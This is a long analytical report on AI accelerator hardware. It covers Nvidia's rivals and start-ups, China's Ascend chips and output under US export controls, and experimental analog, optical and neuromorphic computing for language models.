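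**SambaNova**, founded in 2017 by a former chip executive and two Stanford professors, sold complete systems for both training and inference. Its customers included US national laboratories. In 2021 investors valued it at over $5 billion. In April 2025 it cut about 15% of its staff and dropped training to focus on inference. Intel then negotiated to buy it for a reported $1.6 billion, but the talks failed. SambaNova instead raised $350 million in February 2026, with Intel among the investors, and announced a new inference chip.

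SambaNova's systems trained BLOOMChat, a well-known model that Ríos and colleagues mention. But BLOOMChat is a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, whose developers had done the expensive pretraining on Nvidia GPUs.

**Cerebras** promised to make training simpler by putting a whole model on one giant chip, or at least by sparing programmers the work of dividing it among thousands of chips. It trained its Cerebras-GPT models entirely on its own machines and released them in March 2023. The largest had 13 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 three years earlier.

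For a long time Cerebras had few large customers. G42, an Abu Dhabi company and Cerebras investor, provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. The business changed when Cerebras began selling very fast inference later that year. In January 2026, OpenAI placed an order worth more than $10 billion, making Cerebras the only start-up covered here with a large contract from a frontier lab. That order is for less than a twentieth of the capacity that OpenAI has ordered from Broadcom and AMD.

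**Groq** also competed on speed. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded it in 2016. The American foundry GlobalFoundries made its first chip on an old 14 nm process. The design also needed no HBM or advanced packaging, so Groq avoided nearly all the suppliers that limit Nvidia's other rivals. But customers came more slowly than it had hoped, and in mid-2025 it reportedly cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $2 billion to $500 million.

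In December 2025 Nvidia bought a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, nearly three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the company in September. Ross and other leading staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq continued under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service. Competition authorities may see the deal as effectively an acquisition. It was very good for Groq's investors, but it left customers who wanted an alternative to Nvidia unsure whether the remaining company could develop new chips without the people who had designed its existing ones.

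**Taalas**, a Canadian company founded in 2023, wires a model's weights permanently into the chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. Its first product, announced in February 2026, runs the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Taalas claimed 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, at a twentieth of the usual hardware cost and a tenth of the power. It reached these figures partly by storing the weights with very few bits, which made the answers somewhat worse.

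Each new model needs a new chip, although Taalas says it can make the switch in about two months by changing only two of the chip's layers. Such chips could suit a company that runs the same small model for a year. They can't be used to train a frontier model, because training changes the weights, which are fixed in the chip.

### Demand, capital and staff

The companies whose alternative chips succeeded had their own use for them, plenty of money and experienced engineers. Google had all of these before it built its first TPU. Amazon has a huge cloud business, and its customer Anthropic helped it improve Trainium. Anthropic was using around 70% of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had disclosed by early 2026.

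The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* gives an economic reason for this pattern. A company that owns both the chips and the services that run on them can guarantee enough volume to pay for designing the chips. According to the article, several platforms will probably survive, but not dozens. It adds that newer, cheaper platforms have always undercut older ones eventually, so Nvidia's position may not be permanent.

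Specialist staff are scarce, and a surprising number come from Google, including Groq's founder and some of Anthropic's compiler experts. Part of the seemingly independent success outside Nvidia therefore stems from Google's investment from 2013 onward.

Tesla is an exception to this pattern. It had demand from its self-driving software, plenty of money and a strong chip team, but it disbanded the group behind its Dojo training computer in August 2025 and bought more chips from Nvidia and others. It has since revived the project, which The Next Platform suspects is partly a way to get cheaper GPUs. Demand, money and talent evidently aren't enough if the chip is late or performs worse than those the company can buy.

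AMD is a different kind of exception because it has no large AI service of its own. It has used shares to secure orders from companies that have one, much as Broadcom has used guarantees. Cerebras, too, had an investor as its main customer for years. So a chip designer doesn't need its own demand if it can win a large commitment from someone else, which usually takes capital. Intel had money and engineers but never found a customer of that size for its accelerators, and Huxiu describes its success as limited.

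There are also very few cases, and most of the successful companies had every advantage at once. We can't tell from them which advantage mattered most, or whether a start-up with an outstanding chip and modest funding might still succeed.

### Has a cheaper chip brought anyone to the frontier?

Anthropic is the best candidate outside China. It was founded in 2021, has reached the frontier, and uses TPUs and Trainium on a large scale. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, attributes Anthropic's choice of TPUs to their price and performance, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the same of Trainium. Both executives have an interest in promoting their companies' chips, but the cost estimates for TPUs are consistent with Kurian's explanation.

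Anthropic could probably have raised enough money to pay for its compute even without cheaper alternatives to Nvidia's chips. As a rough calculation, suppose that half of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to chips that cost 30% less than equivalent Nvidia GPUs. With Nvidia's chips alone, the same work would have cost about $10.8 billion, or $1.9 billion more. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April alone and may invest up to $20 billion more.

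Anthropic might not have found enough GPUs to buy, however. Tom Brown, who led the company's move to other chips, has said that finding enough computing power is the bottleneck for all its progress. TPUs and Trainium probably helped Anthropic more by adding to its supply of computing power than by lowering the price.

Amazon and Google, which supplied the chips, also agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic then spent much of the money on their clouds. Patel and colleagues report that Google agreed to have no voting rights and to limit its stake to 15%, partly to get TPUs used outside the company. A start-up without such backers could have rented the same chips, but not as many.

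xAI, now part of SpaceX, took a different route. Musk founded it in 2023, and within about two years it had a model close to the best, built on a cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. It paid Nvidia's prices and got there quickly because it had the capital. OpenAI became a leader on Nvidia's hardware as well, long before it had a chip of its own.

No company outside China is known to have reached the frontier because its chips were cheaper. The record is a biased sample, though, because failures are much harder to see than successes. A private start-up that closes rarely publishes accounts, and a lab that tries a chip and gives up on it has no reason to announce it. Some failures are also hidden inside larger companies. Intel bought the start-up Nervana in 2016 and abandoned its chips in 2020, after buying another AI chip company, Habana. Most of the roughly 150 firms designing AI chips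 have never published a benchmark or named a large customer, and many probably aim at phones, cars or cameras instead of data centers. The five start-ups described here all raised far more money than is typical, so their results are a poor guide to a start-up's chance of success.

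## China as a test of building AI without leading GPUs

China since 2022 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in building AI without leading GPUs. Chinese companies turned to alternative chips because they couldn't freely buy the best ones. The United States has barred exports of Nvidia's leading chips to China since October 2022. Chinese firms also can't have TSMC make advanced AI chips for them, buy EUV machines from ASML or, since December 2024, legally import HBM. They have plenty of almost everything else. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy, level with them in AI models and well behind them in semiconductors.

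### Why the test is imperfect

Chinese firms still obtained large quantities of the restricted memory and chips. According to Epoch AI, they stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, just before the HBM controls took effect. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, got around the foundry ban by buying TSMC wafers through a shell company. It obtained nearly three million dies this way, according to Chris McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. When engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

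Smugglers brought in finished chips too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines court cases with journalists' accounts of the gray market, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It excludes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, a practice US rules generally still allowed in April 2026.

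US policy has also changed several times. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. It relented in July, and in December said it would allow sales of the much stronger H200. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, and that Nvidia no longer counts on any data-center revenue from China.

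Because of these leaks, a good Chinese model isn't evidence of good Chinese chips unless its developer says which chips it was trained on. China is also a harsher test than it looks, because a rival to Nvidia such as AMD can still use TSMC and imported HBM. Huawei's difficulties mostly show what happens to a chip designer that loses access to its manufacturers.

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points.

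### How good and how cheap Ascend chips are

Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for prefill. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has 144 gigabytes of faster memory. Both perform about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At 4 bits, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either, but has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT.

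Nobody has published a reliable price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, half the price of a B300. At that price, the 950DT costs about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $16,000 for the B300, though the two chips cost the same per unit of memory bandwidth.

Huawei's expected revenue suggests lower prices. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or about $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects it to make. However, Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centers, and half of the total are 950PRs, which have cheaper memory, so a 950DT probably costs more than this average.

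The Ascend 950DT is better value for inference than for training. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) modeled both companies' systems and estimated that one GB300 does the inference work of about three 950DTs, but the training work of eight to ten. At $20,000 per 950DT, Huawei's chips would therefore cost around one and a half times as much as Nvidia's for the same inference work, and four to five times as much for the same training work. At $8,000, they would be about 40% cheaper for inference but still cost up to twice as much for training. These ratios are modeled rather than measured, but they fit how Chinese labs use the chips.

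### Production, yield and memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Its figures for Nvidia are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, though it could be 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

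The memory in these chips shows how much Huawei still relies on foreign parts.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower conventional memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment. Its best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the one TSMC uses for Rubin.

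If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the yield, or share of dies that work, falls exponentially with the area of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would. The same defect rate implies yields of 18% for the 910C's dies, at about 665 square millimeters, and 35% for the 950's, at about 400. SMIC's real yields aren't public, but Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller to get more working silicon from each wafer. At this defect rate, it would get about twice as much.

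HBM limits production more than processors do. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, only began to produce it in quantity in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the gap with Nvidia would be the product of two ratios:

2026: 73 times less usable HBM × 2.7 times less computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times less usable HBM × 9 times less computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

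Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1%. Memory would improve quickly, but Nvidia's faster chip improvements would offset most of the gain. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese designers other than Huawei add some capacity. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put Cambricon's 2025 shipments at 142,000 chips, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. A lab can't easily combine different makes in one training run, because each has its own software and interconnects, but it can use them for separate jobs such as inference. These companies also compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM.

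### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the older 910Cs across 16 racks into one machine. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s, so the system is equivalent to around 300 H100s, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 B300s. Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to get about 1.7 times the rated speed.

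Copper cables are enough inside Nvidia's rack, but signals between Huawei's racks have to travel as light. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, one CloudMatrix contains 6,912 optical modules. The modules use power and break down. Even if each lasted 50 years on average, one would fail every two or three days.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 42 of these systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or roughly 550 kilowatts each. They also estimate that a 910C uses three times as much energy per token as a 950DT, which is about as efficient as Nvidia's GB300. If these estimates are right, Huawei's installed systems use much more energy for inference than Nvidia's, but its new ones could use only slightly more.

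The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to link up to 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can no longer connect every chip to every other at full speed. Messages to distant chips pass through several shared connections, which may be congested, so performance depends heavily on whether programmers can keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

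In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire says he thinks Huawei's real limit is the number of systems it can build. Even if linking chips has no drawbacks, he says, putting 15,000 of them in one system gives little advantage to a company that can make only four such systems.

### The Horinger data center

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses 170 megawatts and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much as the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Analysts used satellite images of the cooling towers to see when each building started up, then worked out how many Ascend 910B and 910C chips the cooling equipment could support. The site should grow to the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

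A site of Horinger's current size would have been the world's largest in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reasonably argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them in one lab. It argues that China could already match the leading US training clusters, which then had about 100,000 GPUs, and might keep up for a while before reaching a limit at millions of chips. Horinger suggests that China is reaching this limit early, at least with its own hardware. A lab could still assemble a larger cluster from smuggled or imported Nvidia chips.

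### Models trained on Chinese chips

At least five models have been trained entirely on Chinese chips, if their developers' statements are accurate.

| Model | Type | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Language | May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascends |
| GLM-Image | Images | January 2026 | Ascends |
| JuZhou 1.0 | Images | June 2026 | 224 Hygon K100s |
| LongCat-2.0 | Language | June 2026 | More than 50,000, maker not named |
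| Intern Lumina U2 | Images | October 2026 | Ascends |

LongCat-2.0 is the strongest case. Meituan, a food-delivery company, writes in Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* that it trained the model on over 35 trillion tokens without once having to go back to an earlier saved copy. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight and token, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate:

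6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan says it used a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. It has said that each chip has less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which suggests they are Ascend 910Bs or something similar. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, the final run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan hasn't disclosed the actual time or the number of failures, so outsiders can tell that the claim is plausible but can't tell how efficient the run was.

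The model is good but not at the frontier. In Meituan's own comparison, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2% but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. In independent tests, it performed closer to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

The 30% in that calculation comes from Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which reports this utilization on about 6,000 Ascend chips and performance comparable to DeepSeek R1's. Huawei built the chips, the software and the model, so an ordinary customer might not have matched that utilization.

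The image models are much smaller projects. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* reports that the start-up Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, trained GLM-Image using only Huawei's servers and software. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that GLM-Image scored 84.8% on a test of how well pictures match detailed descriptions, compared with 88.6% for the Chinese rival Seedream 4.5. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) shows that Huawei isn't the only Chinese option. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), like Meituan, identifies memory per chip as the main constraint on training.

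Claims about larger Z.ai and DeepSeek models are less certain. *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face, repeats a report that Z.ai trained its 744-billion-weight GLM-5 entirely on Ascends. This is disputed, since Z.ai itself announced only support for running the model on Chinese chips.

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimates that the larger model trails the best US models by three to six months in reasoning. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of the training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but neither company has said which part. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the company's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that this would be enough for DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training (the reinforcement learning and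 fine-tuning that follow pretraining). They found no proof that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for pretraining.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. It now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that these are for inference and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. The order is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production for 2026, so it may take a while to fill.

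Even inference can be hard to set up. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes running two DeepSeek-based models on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's version of vLLM and switch off several features that would have made the models faster. When the model was split into stages, one bug corrupted the output without any error message. Under sustained load, hardware faults repeatedly stopped the service. Both models eventually ran correctly. The study covers one machine and does not compare it with Nvidia hardware, but it gives a good idea of the labor not included in a low chip price.

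### Do the controls delay or stimulate Chinese chips?

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in December 2025 that Huawei can't catch up. He helped shape US policy on these chips at the National Security Council, so he has some stake in the answer. Nvidia's best chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's. From the companies' published plans, he calculated that they would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He also made two forecasts of Huawei's output, which can now be compared with Epoch AI's estimates.

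| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips in 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips in 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Computing power relative to Nvidia's in 2026 | Under 3% | 4% | Under 4% |

Huawei has made far more chips than McGuire thought likely, partly because it used foreign parts. His conclusion still holds because he also tested it against a 2026 scenario more favorable to Huawei. Epoch AI also expects a gap of about 17.5 times between the best chips in 2027. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei would need around 200 million chips and 11 million wafers to match Nvidia that year, while TSMC's entire output is about 17 million wafers.

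The opposing view is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from inside Huawei that Chinese firms have largely overcome the US restrictions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that models designed for Chinese hardware could eventually put China at the center of AI development. Labs that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults in its software, which helps Huawei fix them.

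The sales figures support part of this. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI GPU market in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expect that to fall to about 8% in the coming years. Shares in the Chinese memory maker CXMT rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in July 2026, and the internet company ByteDance has agreed to buy $7 billion of its memory. Some of the demand for Chinese chips comes from Beijing's pressure to avoid Nvidia, so Washington's controls are not the only cause.

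The evidence for a self-sufficient rival is weaker. Huawei's output grew almost 1.9-fold in a year, but a designer had to grow about 2.5-fold to keep its share of the world's new computing power. A third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

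Huawei's history also suggests that it would be stronger without the controls. McGuire points out that in 2019 Huawei designed the world's most powerful AI chip, at least on paper, and TSMC made it. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei produced no AI chips until 2024, and the chip it made then was substantially worse. Both sides can be right about the effect they emphasize, because the controls have probably sped up Chinese manufacturing of chips and memory while slowing the supply of computing power to Chinese AI labs.

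IFP, another Washington think tank, estimates that if Nvidia sold China all the H200s that US policy might permit, Chinese labs would get about four times as much computing power as China could make in 2026. The chips would help the labs train better models right away, but they might also take customers from Huawei, which is presumably one reason Beijing has been reluctant to allow the purchases.

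The balance could change after 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack two layers of processor circuits in its 2030 Ascend, to fit in more transistors without EUV machines. Nvidia's stacked chips should arrive about two years earlier and be made on a much denser process. CSIS expects China to also look for alternatives to conventional chip manufacturing, including brain-inspired chips, where US controls are weaker.

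## Laboratory results for analog, optical and other unconventional chips

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research, hopes unconventional chips can make AI hardware more than a thousand times cheaper. By late 2026, researchers had used such chips to classify small images and run large parts of language models with billions of weights. The savings they measured were far smaller than ARIA's target, and most of the large figures in this field are projections.

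### ARIA's thousandfold target

Suraj Bramhavar, the director of ARIA's programme, set out the reasoning in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (2023), a paper for public comment. He argues that the long exponential improvement of digital computers has ended, and that nature proves much more efficient computing is possible. Natural systems combine memory and computation, work with noise instead of suppressing it, and don't run in fixed time steps. AI is a good place to copy them because neural networks tolerate some imprecision.

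Bramhavar identifies three operations that physical processes might do efficiently: matrix multiplication, matrix inversion and random sampling. For multiplication, he cites studies that project efficiency gains of over 1,000 times, though only at limited precision. He warns that moving data also takes time and energy, so a new chip has to reduce those too or do enough work at once that the transfer adds little to each operation. If such chips succeeded, AI would depend less on the most advanced factories.

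The programme began in 2024 with 12 research projects. ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) says they concentrated on training in large data centers and on circuits that existing factories can already mass-produce. ARIA turned down several optical proposals it thought excellent. A few months later, the funded teams discussed whether to aim for operations per watt instead of cost. Bramhavar's *Moving Targets in AI* (2025) reports that they kept the cost target because hardware specifications leave out too much. ARIA also decided to fund regular measurements of commercial hardware until autumn 2027, since a thousandfold saving means little without a current baseline.

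In February 2026 ARIA added the Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups can test new hardware in complete racks. CommonAI (2026), the non-profit that runs the Lab, announced a first grant of £16 million out of a planned £50 million. The government has since added £20 million, and ARIA's *Scaling Compute* puts the backing for the whole programme at nearly £100 million. That is a lot for research of this kind, but Nvidia's operating expenses come to that much in less than two days.

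In 2024 ARIA wanted to cut the cost of training large models, but its *Scaling Compute* (September 2026) describes the target as the cost of running large-scale AI, and the Lab tests inference. This shift matters for access to the frontier because a company can't build a new model with hardware that only runs finished ones.

Three of the Lab's four clusters use fairly ordinary accelerators. One is designed to get useful performance from cheap and older GPUs, and another divides work among different kinds of accelerator. The third connects AMD's GPUs through an optical network from the start-up Oriole. Oriole calls it the first large AI system on a purely optical network, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD* (2026). Only the fourth cluster, from the Oxford company Lumai, does arithmetic in an unconventional way. ARIA's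 September article gives no speed or cost measurements for the first three clusters, and the Lab announced Lumai's deployment only in November.

### Multiplying with electric currents

Analog in-memory computing multiplies inputs by a model's weights in the same memory cells that store the weights. Each cell represents a weight by its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. Suppose a chip has to multiply the inputs 1 and 2 by a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4). It stores each unit of weight as 10 microsiemens of conductance and applies each unit of input as 0.1 volts.

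Ohm's law states that the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage, so every cell does one multiplication. Kirchhoff's current law states that currents flowing into the same wire add up, so the wire does the addition:

first output: 20 µS × 0.1 V + 10 µS × 0.2 V = 2 µA + 2 µA = 4 µA

second output: 30 µS × 0.1 V + 40 µS × 0.2 V = 3 µA + 8 µA = 11 µA

The outputs are 4 and 11, which is correct. If the chip then applies the inputs 3 and 1, it gets 7 and 13, which completes the multiplication of two 2×2 matrices. A larger array does thousands of these multiplications at once while the weights stay in their cells.

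The rest of the computer is digital, so a digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter turns each output current back into a number. Both converters round, and the cells are imprecise too. If the last cell ends up at 42 microsiemens instead of 40, the second output is 11.4 microamps instead of 11. A converter with levels 2 microamps apart would round this to 12, an error of 9%. Conductance also drifts over time, and reading a cell adds random noise.

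In *Analog Foundation Models*, IBM researchers Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models cope with such errors. They simulated the errors of a real 64-core analog chip in Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with more than 3 billion weights, then retrained the model with artificial errors so that it learned to tolerate them. The retraining took 96 older Nvidia GPUs about 230 hours, or roughly 22,000 GPU-hours.

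Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, found a way to avoid retraining. They simulated Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, on arrays of resistive memory one day after programming, with 6-bit output converters. A few very large values cause much of the error, because fitting them into an array's range leaves too few levels to separate the small ones. Karfakis and Gupta therefore subtract the average input beforehand and mix the remaining values so that none stands out. Digital circuits undo both changes afterward.

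In *Beyond Autoregression*, the Chinese team of Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) went further and used a cluster of 16 physical analog flash-memory chips to multiply by the stored weights, doing everything else digitally. They compared Llama 3, which writes its answer from left to right, with LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in masked text over many rounds. Both models have about 8 billion weights.

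| Model | Analog hardware | Accuracy without analog errors (%) | With errors (%) | With errors, after adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Simulated | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Phi-4 | Simulated | 74.4 | 27.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 | 16 chips with digital support | 74.8 | 51.2 | not tested |
| LLaDA | 16 chips with digital support | 70.2 | 62.8 | not tested |

The studies used different tests and error levels, so figures can be compared only within a row. The last two rows come from a test of school mathematics, where one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong.

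LLaDA loses less accuracy because it can leave uncertain words open until it has filled in more of the text. Llama 3 has to build on each word it has generated, even if an analog error produced that word. Increasing LLaDA's rounds from 64 to 512 cut the loss due to analog errors from 40% of its score to 4%, but raised the energy per answer from 0.41 to 3.15 joules. Compensating for analog errors would therefore use some of the energy that analog hardware saves.

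Feng and colleagues don't compare this energy use with a GPU's. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's old A100 for models that fit on the chips. The advantage over a current GPU would be smaller.

These models are also small. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of large language models covered only those with about 1 to 3 billion weights. Phi-4 is several times larger but has less than a hundredth as many weights as Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

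### Multiplying with light

An optical chip can represent an input by the brightness of a light and a weight by the fraction of that light that a filter lets through. If a light of brightness 10 passes through a filter that transmits 30%, the result is 3. If a second light of brightness 5 passes through a filter that transmits 80%, the result is 4, and a detector that catches both beams measures the sum, 7. The multiplication itself takes almost no energy, but producing the light, setting the filters and reading the detector all take energy.

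*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine with 16 tiny light-emitting diodes, two panels of adjustable pixels that hold the weights, and 16 detectors. One panel holds the positive weights and the other the negative ones, because light can't have negative brightness. Analog electronics process the detectors' signals and send them back to the diodes, and the loop repeats until the values settle.

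The machine handles 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it works through 16 small networks in turn. It classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation of the machine in 99.8% of cases. In the 256-weight version, about 98% of the network's weights were in ordinary digital layers before and after the optical part. A model with a trillion weights would be more than 200 million times larger than the 4,096-weight version.

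The core of the machine is also faster than the machine as a whole. One pass around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and a typical answer settles after nine passes, or 180 nanoseconds. Kalinin and colleagues then read the result over 6,400 nanoseconds, about 35 times as long, to average out the noise. Their best-known figure, over 100 times the energy efficiency of leading GPUs, is a projection for a future version of the machine.

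Other optical processors are small too. The one in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) has nine inputs and three outputs, though it fits in a standard rack and works with PyTorch. Optical chips should become more efficient as they grow, because they do more multiplications for each signal they send or read. A chip with 16 inputs and 16 outputs does 256 multiplications for every 32 signals, while one with 1,000 of each does a million for every 2,000. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who work for the optical-chip company Lightelligence, also expect efficiency to rise rapidly with scale.

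Lumai makes the boldest commercial claims. In April, Lumai (2026) announced a server that runs versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion weights. Its optical part does the core mathematics, while digital chips handle control and software. In November, Lumai (2026) said its servers could cut a data center's power consumption by 90% and the total cost of ownership to about a tenth of a GPU system's. ARIA considers Lumai's platform the most mature optical one it has evaluated, and the Lab will test the company's claims.

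The savings may not apply to most work. Lumai's servers are intended for prefill, when the model reads the input, and leave decode to ordinary chips. The company claims that the combination is at least 16 times as energy-efficient as ordinary chips alone. Even if prefill took no energy, a 16-fold gain would be possible only if decode and everything else had used at most a sixteenth, or about 6%, of the original energy. That might be true when a model writes a short summary of a long document. A chatbot that writes long answers would save much less.

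Light can also carry data between chips. Lightelligence, which sells optical connections and switches as well as optical computing, now argues that the industry's main problem has shifted from making chips faster to moving data among them (Li, 2026, *WAIC 2026*). Optical connections and switches could make large clusters of GPUs more efficient, which would help Nvidia as much as its rivals.

### Spiking and thermodynamic chips

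Spiking chips, also called neuromorphic chips, imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives. If its threshold is 10 and signals of 4, 3 and 5 arrive, it sends a spike to other neurons after the third and resets its total. Neurons that receive no signals do almost no work. The chip also stores each neuron's weights beside that neuron, so it doesn't have to fetch them from a separate memory.

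Intel's Loihi 2 is the best-known recent example. Its circuits are digital, so it avoids the converters and noise of analog chips. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the chip. Most of these weights have only three possible values (negative, zero and positive), so the chip can replace matrix multiplication with additions and subtractions.

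Abreu and colleagues estimate that Loihi 2, serving one user, generates 41.5 tokens a second at 405 millijoules per token. A similar-sized model on a small Nvidia chip for robots and other devices generated about 14 tokens a second at 723 millijoules per token. The Loihi 2 figures are preliminary and based on implementing one of the model's repeated blocks on a single chip.

An H100 running the same model as Loihi 2 used 25 times as much energy per token to generate text for one user, because most of the GPU was idle. But the H100 was nearly 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 at reading a 16,000-token input, and used about a quarter of the energy per token. Data centers keep their GPUs busy by serving many users at once, so Loihi 2's advantage probably applies mainly to phones, robots and other small devices.

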